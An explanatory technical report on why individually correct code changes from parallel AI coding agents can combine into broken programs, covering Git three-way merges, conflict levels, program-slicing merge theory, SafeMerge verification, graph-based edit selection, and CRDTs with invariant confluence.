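# How individually correct changes by parallel AI agents combine into broken systems

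## How two correct changes can make a broken program

A semantic conflict is a failure that two changes to a program cause together, although each change works alone. Such failures have occurred for as long as several people have edited one program at the same time. AI coding agents, which use a language model to read, edit and test code with little supervision, have made the problem more pressing because developers now often run several of them at once on one project. Each agent submits a change that passes its tests, but when a person or another program combines the changes, the result can have a fault that neither agent's version had. Shared data can go wrong in the same way. If two agents each check a bank balance and find enough money for a withdrawal, their withdrawals can together overdraw the account.

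### Branches, merges and tests

Programmers keep a project's files in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every past version. The stored history of a project is its repository, and each saved version is a commit. A branch is a line of commits that can grow apart from the others. Most projects release the program from a main branch. To add something, a programmer starts a new branch from the main branch, works on it, and later brings the changes back. The commit where the two branches split is their base.

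The usual way to bring changes back is a pull request, a set of changes that the author submits for review. Reviewers read the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and approve it or ask for more work. Meanwhile a server automatically builds the program with the change and runs the project's tests, short pieces of code that each call some part of the program and compare the result with the expected one. Continuous integration is the practice of merging often and building and testing each change this way. Shen, Gulzar and colleagues describe it in *A Characterization Study of Merge Conflicts in Java Projects* as a way to avoid "integration hell", in which a team merges large pieces of work just before a release and spends days untangling them.

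According to Git's manual, Git merges two changed versions of a file by comparing both with their common ancestor. If an area of the file changed in only one version, Git takes the text from that version. If both versions contain the same change, Git takes it once. If the area changed differently in each, Git stops and leaves both texts in the file, between markers, for someone to resolve. This is called a three-way merge. In the five-line example below, the two changed versions are called Left and Right.

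| Line | Base | Left | Right | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `price = 100` | `price = 80` | `price = 100` | `price = 80` |
| 2 | `shipping = 5` | `shipping = 5` | `shipping = 5` | `shipping = 5` |
| 3 | `total = price + shipping` | `total = price + shipping` | `total = price + shipping` | `total = price + shipping` |
| 4 | `print("Thank you")` | `print("Thank you")` | `print("Thank you")` | `print("Thank you")` |
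| 5 | `print(total)` | `print(total)` | `print("Total:", total)` | `print("Total:", total)` |

Left lowered the price, Right labelled the total, and the merged program does both. Git needs the base to merge them, because Left and Right alone don't show whether line 1 went from 100 to 80 or from 80 to 100. If Right had also changed line 1, to 90, Git would have reported a textual conflict.

Git merges text without running the program or recording which lines depend on which. De Jesus, Bonifácio and Borba (2023) explain in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* that merge tools of this kind report a conflict when two changes touch the same or consecutive lines, so a single untouched line between them is enough for a clean merge. This rule can produce false alarms. Shen and colleagues inspected 385 textual conflicts by hand and classed 65 as false alarms, in which the two sides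 had only edited neighbouring lines. The rule also misses real conflicts, because two edits ten lines or ten files apart merge without a warning even if they depend on each other completely.

### How coding agents work side by side

Agents working in parallel usually each get their own copy of the code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the copy is a "worktree", a separate directory that has its own files and branch but shares the original repository's history. By default, a new worktree starts from the main branch. According to Anthropic's documentation, one command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each in its own worktree. OpenAI's coding app also has worktrees, and OpenAI says in *Introducing the Codex app* that several agents can work on one repository "without conflicts".

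That promise holds for work in progress, since no agent overwrites another's half-finished file. But the same separation means that an agent does not see what the others are changing unless a person or a messaging tool tells it. Anthropic's training course *Parallel sessions and subagents* also advises splitting work into tasks that touch different files, and running tasks that share files one after another in a single session. This should prevent most textual conflicts, but it does much less to prevent semantic ones, since code in one file routinely calls code in another. As the programmer Adron Hall writes in a blog post, "A clean merge only proves Git could combine the files" (Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*).

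AI agents' work already often overlaps. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in 2,807 repositories, and found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository. The overlap was concentrated in 40.2% of the repositories, and the rest had none. Because a pull request stays open until someone merges or closes it, the 79.4% includes changes that were waiting at the same time, as well as agents working at the same time. Waiting matters just as much for semantic conflicts, because an unmerged change can become incompatible with the main branch at any time.

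### The price-cache example

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, which presents a benchmark of agents that cannot see each other's work, illustrate the problem with a service that looks up prices. Slightly rewritten, the base has one function that reads a price from the database and one that changes it:

```python
def get_price(item):
    return db[item]

def update_price(item, price):
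    db[item] = price
```

Agent A has the task of making reads faster. It adds a cache, a store of earlier answers that saves a trip to the database. A cached price goes out of date when the real one changes, so A also makes the update function throw the old copy away:

```python
saved = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in saved:
        saved[item] = db[item]
    return saved[item]

def update_price(item, price):
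    db[item] = price
    saved.pop(item, None)      # discard the old copy
```

Agent B, starting from the same base, has the task of letting shop staff change many prices in one go:

```python
def bulk_update(new_prices):
    db.update(new_prices)
```

Suppose B puts its function in a new file. The two changes then have no file in common, so Git merges them without a conflict. Suppose also that the database holds a price of 100 for item x and the cache is empty. A customer looks up x, and the service returns 100 and caches it. A member of staff then runs the bulk update, which writes 80 to the database but doesn't change the cached copy. When the next customer looks up x, the service returns the cached 100 instead of 80. It keeps returning 100 until somebody changes x through the old function or restarts the service.

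It is hard to attribute the mistake to either agent, because it arises only when their changes are combined. A's cache depends on an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state of the system. The invariant is that no saved copy may remain after the price changes. It holds in A's version because `update_price` is the only function that writes prices. B's version has no copies to discard, and B could not have written the missing line because `saved` does not exist in the code B was editing.

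The obvious tests also miss the bug. A would naturally test that reading a price, changing it through `update_price` and reading it again returns the new price. That test still passes on the merged program. B would test that a read after a bulk update returns the new price. That also passes on the merged program if the cache starts empty, because the read goes to the database. A test that reads a price, runs a bulk update and reads the price again would fail. A could not have written this test because it had no bulk update to call, and B had little reason to write it because an earlier read makes no difference in a program without a cache.

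### Levels of conflict

Shen and colleagues looked for conflicts in past merges by merging the text, then building the result, then running the tests. They went on to a later step only when the earlier one had succeeded and Left and Right could each pass the later step alone, so that a failure pointed to the combination. Each step reveals one level of conflict, and a fourth level consists of conflicts that pass all three steps.

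| Level | Left's change | Right's change | Combined result | Does Git report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual conflict | `limit = 4` becomes `limit = 40` | `limit = 4` becomes `limit = 20` | No merged program until someone chooses | Yes |
| Build conflict | The definition `send(text)` becomes `send(text, priority)` | Adds a call, `send("Paid")` | The compiler rejects the call | No |
| Test conflict | `y = f(x)` becomes `y = f(x) + 1` | Some lines below, `if y < 13` becomes `if y + 1 < 13` | The value rises by 2, and a test fails | No |
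| Behaviour no test covers | `if text:` becomes `if text and has_vague_words(text):` | Adds `remove_repeats(text)` inside that `if` | Repeated words stay in most texts | No |

Textual conflicts can involve whole files. Xu and colleagues count cases in which one agent deletes a file that another has edited, or two agents create files with the same name but different contents. Git also stops the merge in these cases.

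A build conflict appears when a compiler translates the merged program into executable form, or when a tool checks the code without running it. Shen and colleagues trace the build conflicts in their sample to broken links between a definition and its uses, as with `send` above. Whether such a break shows up at this stage depends on the programming language. Java's compiler checks every call against the definition, while Python usually raises an error only when it reaches the line. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, an agent writes a function that calls a helper named `wrap1` while a concurrent change renames the helper to `bracket1`. The merge is clean, but the program stops with an undefined-name error the first time the new function runs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a similar failure in an experiment, where a subagent running on GPT-6.1 Sol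 called another subagent's module with an argument that the module did not accept. The call made 34 tests fail until a third subagent repaired the module.

The test conflict in the table, adapted from Shen and colleagues, occurs because two programmers make the same correction in different places. For an input where `f(x)` is 11, either change alone makes the compared value 12, which is under the limit of 13. Both changes together make it 13, so the program takes the error branch. A test with that input passes on Left and Right but fails on the merged program, while a test with an input of 5 passes on every version.

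The text-cleaning case comes from de Jesus and colleagues. The base program removes vague words such as "possibly" from a text. Right adds a step that removes repeated words, so that "the the dog" becomes "the dog". Left adds a condition so that the cleaning runs only when there are vague words to remove. In the merged program, Right's step runs only when Left's condition is met. Since "the the dog" contains no vague word, it comes out unchanged, and the program doesn't crash. If Right's author wrote a test with exactly that text, the test fails and this is a test conflict. If the test text also contained "possibly", the test passes and the fault goes into the release. The same defect can therefore belong to either level, depending on the test suite. This is also true of the price cache.

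Researchers disagree about which of these failures to call "semantic conflicts". De Jesus and colleagues distinguish static semantic conflicts, which break the build, from dynamic ones, which change what the program does when it runs, and use "semantic conflict" on its own for the dynamic kind. Xu and colleagues also reserve "semantic" for conflicts that are neither textual nor build conflicts. Shen and colleagues instead use "higher-order conflicts" for build and test conflicts together. A published rate of semantic conflicts in the narrow sense therefore leaves out every merge that failed to compile. From here on, this report uses "semantic conflict" in the wide sense, for any failure of a cleanly merged program, in the build, in the tests or in use, when each change alone was sound.

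### Measuring interference

To count such failures, an experimenter has to separate what the combination broke from what a single change had already broken. Xia and colleagues do this by subtraction. Let F(A) be the set of tests that fail with change A alone, F(B) the set that fail with B alone, and F(A+B) the set that fail on the merged program. Interference is then

F(A+B) \ (F(A) ∪ F(B)),

that is, the tests that fail on the merged program, minus those that fail with any single change. Suppose test 3 fails with A alone, test 4 fails with B alone, and tests 3 and 5 fail after the merge. Test 3 drops out, because A broke it without any help. Test 5 remains, so the interference is one test. With more than two changes, the experimenter subtracts the failures of each change in turn.

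The subtraction works only if every version is run on the same tests. Xia and colleagues at first tested A's version on A's tests, B's version on B's tests, and the merged program on both. Under that procedure, if B's change alone breaks one of A's tests, the failure first appears in the merged program and looks like interference. They corrected the procedure by running the combined set of tests on every version and discarding any edits the agents had made to test files. They also merged the same patches they had tested individually, because a second run of the same agent could have produced different code.

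The number is still a narrow measure. Three newly failing tests may all come from one defect, and the count doesn't measure how serious that defect is. It also leaves out any defect the tests can't detect. With only the two obvious tests described earlier, the merged price service has an interference of zero even though customers see the wrong price.

De Jesus and colleagues take an older and broader definition, based on behaviour rather than tests, from the theory of program merging. Two changes interfere if the merged program fails to preserve the new behaviour of either one, or the base behaviour that neither changed. This definition covers the price cache whatever tests exist, but it also covers combinations that nobody minds. In another of their examples, a function returns the number of corrections that a text needs. Left adds a count of surplus spaces and Right adds a count of repeated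 words, so the merged function returns a total that neither version would give alone, which may well be what both developers wanted. For this reason they call only undesired interference a conflict, but a program cannot easily work out what the developers wanted. Counting failing tests avoids this difficulty by using the tests as a substitute for the developers' intentions.

Xia and colleagues note that three or more changes may fail together even when every pair works, so testing pairs is not enough. A simple case would be a database that accepts only two more connections than the base program uses, and three agents whose changes each open one.

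### Correct against which program?

A change is "individually correct" only with respect to a particular base and set of tests, and its correctness is no longer established once either changes. Each agent ran its tests on the base plus its own change. The shop runs the base plus both changes, a combination that neither agent saw and no reviewer of a single pull request approved.

Code-hosting sites have long had settings to guard against this. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a strict rule that requires an author to bring a branch up to date with the main branch, and pass the checks again, before merging. The company's announcement *Protected Branches Improvements* credits the rule with catching incompatible changes "that don't cause merge conflicts but result in broken code nonetheless". The announcement also introduced a looser setting, because the repeated test runs burdened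 busy teams. If ten agents open pull requests from one commit, and all those still waiting update after each merge, the project needs 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 further test runs. The looser setting requires none of these, but GitHub warns that checks may then fail after the merge. A merge queue automates the strict rule by testing each change together with those ahead of it.

Rerunning tests catches only the problems they cover, so a project depends on review to catch the rest. An approval on GitHub applies to the diff as it stood when the reviewer approved it. A project can choose to cancel approvals when the diff or the base changes, so that the pull request must be reviewed again. A second review would not help much with the price service, because after A's cache has reached the main branch, the diff of B's pull request is still the same two-line function and doesn't show the cache.

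## What theory says about merging code changes

Git's rule for combining text doesn't guarantee anything about what the combined program does. In 1989, Horwitz, Prins and Reps tried to provide such a guarantee in *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs*. They gave what was, to their knowledge, the first formal definition of a correct merge of two changed versions of a program, and an algorithm that either produces such a merge or reports that the changes may interfere.

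### The condition for a safe merge

One natural definition of a correct merge is that the merged program meets the requirements both programmers had in mind. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) still explains semantic conflicts this way. But programmers rarely write their requirements down in a form that a tool could use, so Horwitz and her co-authors used the programs' behaviour instead. They assumed that wherever a changed version computes a different result from the base, its author wanted the difference.

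Their condition follows from that assumption. Where A's result differs from the base's, the merged program must give A's result, and likewise for B. Where neither differs, it must give the base's result. This is Git's rule for lines of text, applied to the values a program computes. The table shows it for one output on one input.

| Base | A | B | The merged program must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
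| 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | No value meets the condition |

When all three versions give different results, the changes interfere and no merge can satisfy the condition. In the earlier example of a function that counts corrections in a text, the base might return 5, A 7 and B 8. The condition then rules out the combined total of 10.

Other failures occur even though a correct merge exists. In an example from Da Silva and colleagues, the base program calls the same function in two places, so it tidies the spaces in a text twice. Two developers each remove the duplication by deleting a different call. The base and both changed versions return tidy text, but the merged program doesn't, because it has no call left. A merge that kept only one of the deletions would have been correct. The same is true of the earlier example of a correction made twice.

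### Program slices

The condition covers every possible input, and nobody can run a program on all of them. Horwitz and her co-authors therefore compared how each version computes a result. A program slice is the set of statements that can affect the value at a chosen point, either directly or through other statements. Here is their base program, rewritten in Python, which adds the numbers from 1 to 10:

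```python
total = 0
x = 1
while x < 11:
    total = total + x
    x = x + 1
```

The slice for the final value of `x` consists of `x = 1`, the loop test and `x = x + 1`. It excludes the two lines that set `total`, because `x` would still end at 11 without them. If a result has the same slice in two versions of a program, both versions compute it the same way, so its value is the same in both.

Suppose A adds a variable that multiplies the ten numbers together, and B adds the line `mean = total / 10` after the loop. The algorithm finds the results whose slices are new or changed in A, does the same for B, and combines those slices with the ones that all three versions share. It then checks that each new or changed slice is the same in the combined program as in the version it came from. Here the check succeeds, and the algorithm outputs a program that computes the sum, the product and the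 mean.

If B is merged with a version C instead of A, the algorithm reports interference and produces no program. C adds a step inside the loop, just after the addition, that increases `total` by 1 if it is above 5. In B the total is 55 and the mean is 5.5, but with C's step the merged program would give a total of 63 and a mean of 6.3. The algorithm detects this without running anything, because C's step would be in the merged program's slice for `mean` but is not in B's.

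*Using Information Flow to Estimate Interference Between Developers Same Method Contributions* (Barros Filho and Borba, 2024) describes the same pattern in billing code. One developer adds a 10% discount on items that cost more than 100, and another uses the running total to calculate the average price. For items priced at 10, 50 and 300, merging the two changes lowers the average from 120 to 110. This is a mistake if the second developer wanted the average list price, but not if they wanted the average price paid.

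When the algorithm does produce a program, a theorem guarantees that it meets the condition on every starting state from which the base, A and B all finish normally. The guarantee holds only for a very small language with assignments, `if` statements, `while` loops and simple variables. It also excludes any input on which one of the three versions crashes. In the price cache example, reading a price, running a bulk update and reading the price again causes an error in the base and in A, because neither has a bulk update. If an error counts as a result, the condition does apply to this case. The base and A then agree and only B differs, returning 80, so the merged program must also return 80, but it returns 100.

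### Why a safe method rejects good merges

Comparing slices is an approximation, and some approximation is unavoidable. Take any program P and consider this base:

```python
run(P)
x = 0
```

Suppose a program runs some code P and then sets `x` to 0 on its last line, and a change replaces that line with `x = 1`. The two versions end with different values of `x` if P stops, but they behave identically if P runs forever, because neither reaches its last line. A tool that could always tell whether a change affects behaviour could therefore tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Deciding whether two changes interfere is also impossible in general, because if change A sets `x` to 1 on the last line and change B sets it to 2, they interfere exactly when P stops.

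Whether a merge is good is undecidable in general, so a checker that always gives an answer must make mistakes. If it never approves a bad merge, it must reject some good ones. A test suite usually makes the opposite mistake and approves bad merges, because it tries only a few inputs.

It is easy to construct merges that the slicing algorithm wrongly rejects. Suppose a shop charges 5 for shipping. A raises the fee to 9 for parcels over 10 kg, and B lowers it to 2 for parcels under 1 kg. No parcel falls under both rules, so a program with both meets the condition for every weight. But the algorithm reports interference, because the merged program's slice for the fee contains both rules and so matches neither the slice in A nor the one in B. Yang, Horwitz and Reps describe another false alarm in *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations*. If one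 programmer rewrites a calculation without changing its value, and another adds code that uses the value, the original algorithm rejects the merge. Their later algorithm can recognise such rewrites.

False alarms are also common on real code. Barros Filho and Borba used a related technique, which traces whether information can flow from one developer's lines to the other's within the same Java method. They manually inspected 35 merges with such a flow and found actual interference in 15, so a team that blocked every flagged merge would have blocked 20 harmless ones. They thought improvements to the technique could remove about three quarters of the false alarms.

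### Verifying a finished merge

Sousa, Dillig and Lahiri (2018), in *Verifying Semantic Conflict-Freedom in Three-Way Program Merges*, took on a narrower task. Their tool, SafeMerge, doesn't construct a merge. It receives the base, both changed versions and a merged program that someone else has produced, and tries to prove that the merged program is free of conflicts. Write O(s), A(s), B(s) and M(s) for the value that the base, the two variants and the merged program give to some output when they start from state s. The merge is conflict-free if, for every s on which all four finish and for every output:

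- if A(s) ≠ O(s), then M(s) = A(s);
- if B(s) ≠ O(s), then M(s) = B(s);
- otherwise M(s) = O(s).

This is nearly the 1989 condition, but SafeMerge checks it by reasoning about values where the versions differ, instead of assuming that every changed slice changes the result. In the shipping example, each starting state has one weight, and at most one variant differs from the base for that weight.

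The tool first lines up the four programs and turns the statements they share into one program with holes. Each version is then a list of statements that fill the holes. In the authors' simplest example, A and B each add `x = x + 1`, but in different places:

| Version | First hole | Second hole |
|---|---|---|
| Base | empty | empty |
| A | `x = x + 1` | empty |
| B | empty | `x = x + 1` |
| Merged | `x = x + 1` | `x = x + 1` |

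SafeMerge assumes that all four versions start from the same state and works through the shared program. For a shared statement, it usually records only which variables the result depends on, and treats equal inputs as giving equal outputs. For a hole, it builds a "product program", which runs the four fillings together, with their loops in step where possible, and uses this to derive relations between the versions. Here, `x` is one higher than the base's value in A and in B, and two higher in the merged program. An automatic theorem prover called Z3 then tests whether the condition follows from these relations. It doesn't, because A and B agree on a value that differs from the merged program's, so SafeMerge issues a warning.

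Sousa and colleagues tried SafeMerge on 52 past merges from nine Java projects, in which both sides had changed the same method. The tool proved 39 of them conflict-free, at an average of half a second per merge, and gave warnings for the other 13. The researchers confirmed by hand that 11 of the 13 violated the definition of conflict freedom. An ordinary text-based tool had produced three of those 11 merges without reporting a conflict. A violation is not always a bug, since a developer who resolves a merge manually may drop one side's change on purpose.

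These figures cover only code that SafeMerge can handle. The evaluation started with 1,998 merges in which both sides had changed a Java file, and kept 52 after requiring changes to the same method and excluding unsupported language features. SafeMerge can't handle exceptions, concurrency or changes to a method's parameters. It also examines only the class that contains the changed method, and assumes that the methods this class calls in other classes haven't changed. Agents that follow the usual advice to work in separate files will often break that assumption.

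### How much of the work a project can keep

When a project cannot merge all the changes together, it can still merge some of them. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, work out how much improvement the project can always keep by doing so. In their model, several agents start from the same base and each edits a different block, such as a module. A known loss F measures how bad a version is, for instance by counting failed checks. A coordinator tests each edit alone on the base, discards any that does not lower F, and chooses which of the rest to combine.

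Their example is a shop that must apply a discount exactly once, in either its pricing module or its checkout module. Let x1 be 1 if the pricing module applies the discount and 0 if not, let x2 be the same for the checkout module, and let x3 be 1 once someone has fixed an unrelated fault in the receipt. The loss is

F = 2(1 − x1 − x2)² + (1 − x3).

The base has all three at 0. One agent works on each block and changes its value to 1.

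| Edits applied | F | Gain over the base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 |

Measured separately, the edits' gains add up to 5, but merging all of them gains only 1 because the shop then applies the discount twice. A coordinator that accepts the full merge whenever it beats the base would end up with a loss of 2, although merging only edits 1 and 3 brings the loss to 0.

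To choose better, the coordinator uses a dependency graph. F is a sum of terms, each depending on certain blocks. The graph has a point for each block and an edge between two blocks if some term depends on both. In the shop example, the discount term connects blocks 1 and 2, and block 3 has no edges. An independent set is a set of blocks with no edge between any two of them, such as {1, 3}.

How much the coordinator can save depends on the graph's fractional chromatic number, χ_f. Imagine a timetable in which every block is active for one hour in total and connected blocks are never active at the same time. χ_f is the length of the shortest such timetable. Formally, one gives each independent set I a weight λ_I of at least 0, its time in the timetable, so that the weights of the sets containing any given block add up to at least 1. χ_f is the smallest possible sum of the weights. In the shop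 it is 2: one hour for {1, 3} and one for {2}. For five blocks connected in a ring it is 5/2, because there are five pairs of unconnected blocks, and half an hour for each pair gives every block its full hour.

Li and colleagues prove that the coordinator can always keep at least 1/χ_f of the sum of the single gains. Let g_b be the gain from the edit to block b alone, and let W_I be the sum of these gains over an independent set I. No term of F depends on two blocks in I, so each term changes by exactly as much as it would if only one of the edits were present. Merging all the edits in I therefore lowers F by exactly W_I. It remains to show that some independent set has a large enough W_I:

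χ_f · max W_I ≥ Σ_I λ_I W_I = Σ_b g_b (Σ_{I containing b} λ_I) ≥ Σ_b g_b.

The first step holds because the weights add up to χ_f and no set gains more than the best one. The middle step regroups the same sum by block. The last step holds because each block's weights add up to at least 1 and no gain is negative. Dividing by χ_f gives the result. In the timetable, the best hour is at least as good as the average hour. For the shop, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 5/2, and merging edits 1 and 3 gains 3.

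No rule that only selects among the submitted edits can guarantee a share larger than 1/χ_f for every problem with the same graph. By a standard result on linear programs, each block can be assigned a number of at least 0 so that the numbers add up to χ_f in total but to at most 1 within any independent set. In the ring of five, each block gets 1/2. Suppose each edit gains its block's number when applied alone, and each connected pair applied together carries a penalty larger than χ_f. An independent selection then gains at most 1, and any other selection makes the program worse than the base. Since the single gains add up to χ_f, the best possible share is 1/χ_f. For example, if ten edits all conflict with one another and each gains 1, the coordinator can keep only one of them.

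The guarantee is a minimum, and edits can also help each other, so Li and colleagues let the coordinator also evaluate the full combination and keep it if it does better. They also note a drawback of testing each edit separately. If one agent renames a function while another updates the calls to it, each edit breaks the program without the other, and the coordinator discards both.

### What happens when a dependency is missing

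The proof requires a graph that includes every real dependency. Suppose the coordinator in the shop doesn't know that pricing and checkout both affect the discount. Its graph then has no edges, χ_f is 1, and all three edits appear compatible. The coordinator expects to keep the whole gain of 5, which would take the loss from 3 to an impossible −2. The actual loss is 2. In other cases, the combined edits are worse than the base, even though each one improved it when tested alone. An unnecessary edge does less harm because it may weaken the guarantee but doesn't make it false.

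Li and colleagues suggest deriving the graph from declared links between tests and modules, from interfaces, or from cautious static analysis. The tasks in their main repair experiments declare these dependencies in advance, but most repositories don't. Caution can also weaken the guarantee, because one end-to-end test that involves every module connects every pair of blocks. With ten modules, the guaranteed share then falls to one tenth.

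Even a complete graph protects only what F measures. In the price service, B's obvious test depends on both agents' code, so the graph has an edge between the two changes. But if F counts only the two obvious tests, the coordinator still accepts the combination, even though it leads to stale prices.

### Three changes that fail only together

A team might try to find the dependencies by testing changes in pairs. The following example defeats that approach. A Python program has three files, `orders.py`, `prices.py` and `stock.py`, which don't use one another. Each of three agents needs a function that already exists in another file, and imports it on the first line of its own:

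| Agent | File | New first line |
|---|---|---|
| A | `orders.py` | `from prices import get_price` |
| B | `prices.py` | `from stock import in_stock` |
| C | `stock.py` | `from orders import open_orders` |

Each change works alone, and so does every pair. With A and B, for example, Python starts to load `orders.py`, pauses to load `prices.py`, pauses again to load `stock.py`, and then finishes all three. With all three changes, the first line of `stock.py` imports a function from `orders.py`, which Python has only begun to load. The function does not exist yet, so the program stops with an import error. The same error occurs if Python starts with either of the other files. Git merges the changes without a conflict because they are in separate files.

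A graph built from pair tests would have no edges here, so the coordinator would treat all three changes as compatible. The correct graph has all three edges because all three files affect whether the program starts. This graph prevents the crash, but it allows only one change when any two would work.

Running the program once with all three changes reveals the fault. Finding which changes to leave out is harder, because ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. The closest evidence in software testing research on how often faults need three changes concerns input values, not code changes. According to NIST, the US standards institute, one or two values are enough to trigger most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. NIST has seen none that needed more than six. If code changes behave similarly, testing them in pairs would find most conflicts but not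 all.

### How quickly the pairs add up

Even without such three-way failures, the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of agents. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) points out that k simultaneous pull requests form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Ten changes make 45 pairs, and thirty make 435. Suppose each pair independently has a 1% chance of a semantic conflict, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that at least one pair conflicts is then 1 − 0.99^(number of pairs).

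| Changes | Pairs | Expected number of conflicting pairs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 36% |
| 20 | 190 | 1.90 | 85% |
| 30 | 435 | 4.35 | 99% |

The assumption that pairs of changes conflict independently is probably false. A change to a function that the whole program uses can conflict with many others at once, while changes to unrelated parts of a large repository may never conflict. This clustering doesn't affect the expected number of conflicting pairs, but it does affect the chance of at least one conflict. For ten changes, where each of the 45 pairs has a 1% chance of conflicting, that chance could be as low as 1%, if all the pairs always conflict together, or as high as 45%, if no two pairs ever conflict at the same time.

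## What conflict-free data types guarantee and what they leave unprotected

Git stops when two changes touch the same lines, but software can always merge two changed copies of a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT). Preguiça (2018), in *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, defines CRDTs by two properties: anyone can change a copy without contacting the others, and any two copies that have received the same updates are in the same state, which is called strong eventual consistency. Collaborative editors use CRDTs to let several people type in one document at once, and some developers now use them for workspaces that several agents share.

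### How the copies come to agree

Suppose two servers, A and B, each hold a copy of an account with a balance of 100, and each pays out 10. If the copies stored only the balance, both would now show 90. Git would see the same change on both sides and keep 90, which loses one of the withdrawals. A counter CRDT avoids this by storing separate running totals for each server:

| State | Deposits at A | Deposits at B | Withdrawals at A | Withdrawals at B | Balance |
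|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A's copy | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| B's copy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Merged | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The merge takes the larger number in each column. This works because only server A changes A's totals and they never go down, so the larger number is always the newer one. The counter stores deposits and withdrawals separately to keep either total from going down. If A kept a single net figure, a deposit of 10 followed by a withdrawal of 10 would return it to its starting value, and merging with a copy made between the two would undo the withdrawal.

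Taking the larger number has three properties that a merge of this kind needs. Writing x ⊔ y for the merge of states x and y, they are:

- x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x (the merge is commutative);
- (x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z) (it is associative);
- x ⊔ x = x (it is idempotent).

These three properties let the servers exchange copies in any order, in any grouping and more than once, and still end up with the same totals. Adding the numbers would satisfy the first two properties but not the third, so a message that arrived twice would count a withdrawal twice. In general, the possible states need a partial order in which every update moves a copy upwards, and the merge must return the lowest state that is at least as high as both inputs. Other CRDTs send individual operations instead of whole states, and operations made at the same time must then have the same effect in either order.

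Text is harder because an insertion shifts everything after it. In Preguiça's example, two copies start as `012345`. One user inserts `A` at position 2, counting from 0, and another inserts `B` at position 4. If the first copy repeated the second user's instruction, it would insert `B` at position 4 of `01A2345` and get `01A2B345`. The second copy would get `01A23B45`. A text CRDT can instead give each character a permanent identifier and record that `B` belongs between `3` and `4`. Both copies then become `01A23B45`.

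If two people insert text at the same place, a fixed rule decides the order, so the copies still match, but the resulting text may not make sense. *OpSets* (2018) pointed out that some algorithms can mix the two insertions, and that with whole paragraphs the result would probably be unreadable. *The Art of the Fugue* (2023) found this problem in almost all the algorithms it surveyed and presented new ones designed to prevent it.

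### Agreement on a wrong result

Now suppose two agents each want to withdraw 60 from the account, one through each server. Each checks its own server's copy, sees a balance of 100 and goes ahead. When the withdrawals merge, both copies converge on −20. The CRDT has worked as designed, since it has lost no update and the copies agree. But it has no rule against a negative balance, and each agent checked only one copy.

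The same thing happens in code. Suppose two agents editing a shared file each add a function called `format_price`. The CRDT keeps both. TypeScript's compiler rejects a file that implements the same function twice. Python accepts it and uses the later definition, which is harmless if the two are identical. If one takes pounds and the other pence, some prices will be wrong by a factor of 100.

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a CRDT-based workspace for coding agents and describes strong eventual consistency as a property of "how bytes merge, not of semantic compatibility". *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) lists duplicate declarations, mismatched types and broken references among the faults that a CRDT cannot detect. It reports that a preliminary inspection of agents' programs found such conflicts even though every run had converged.

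A CRDT can keep some disagreements visible. If two users set the same field at the same time, one common design keeps the value with the later timestamp and discards the other, while another keeps both. *StateFuse* (2026), a shared memory for agents, stores contradictions as explicit conflicts. This helps when two agents write different values for one fact, but it would not help with the overdraft, because two withdrawals don't contradict each other.

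### Which rules survive a merge

Merging does preserve some rules. If both agents had made deposits, the merged balance could not have been negative. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) identifies exactly when servers can preserve an invariant without coordinating with one another. The condition, called invariant confluence, depends on both the invariant and the transactions. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as a unit, such as checking a balance and withdrawing money.

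Transactions are invariant-confluent if, whenever two servers start from the same valid state and run them separately, passing only through valid states, merging the results gives another valid state. Formally, if I(D) is true when state D satisfies the invariant, then I(D₁ ⊔ D₂) must be true for every two states D₁ and D₂ that the servers can reach in this way from a common ancestor. The common ancestor corresponds to the base in a three-way merge. Withdrawals fail the test because two valid balances of 40 can merge into −20.

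Bailis and his co-authors proved that a system can have all of the following properties if its transactions are invariant-confluent, and only then:

- every copy satisfies the invariant at all times;
- a server commits every transaction whose data it can reach, unless the transaction cancels itself or would break the invariant on that server's copy;
- servers that can communicate eventually hold the same data;
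- no transaction has to wait for or consult another.

One direction of the proof gives a procedure in which each server runs a transaction on its own copy, commits it if the result is valid, and merges its copy with those of the other servers whenever it can. Invariant confluence guarantees that the merged copies are valid.

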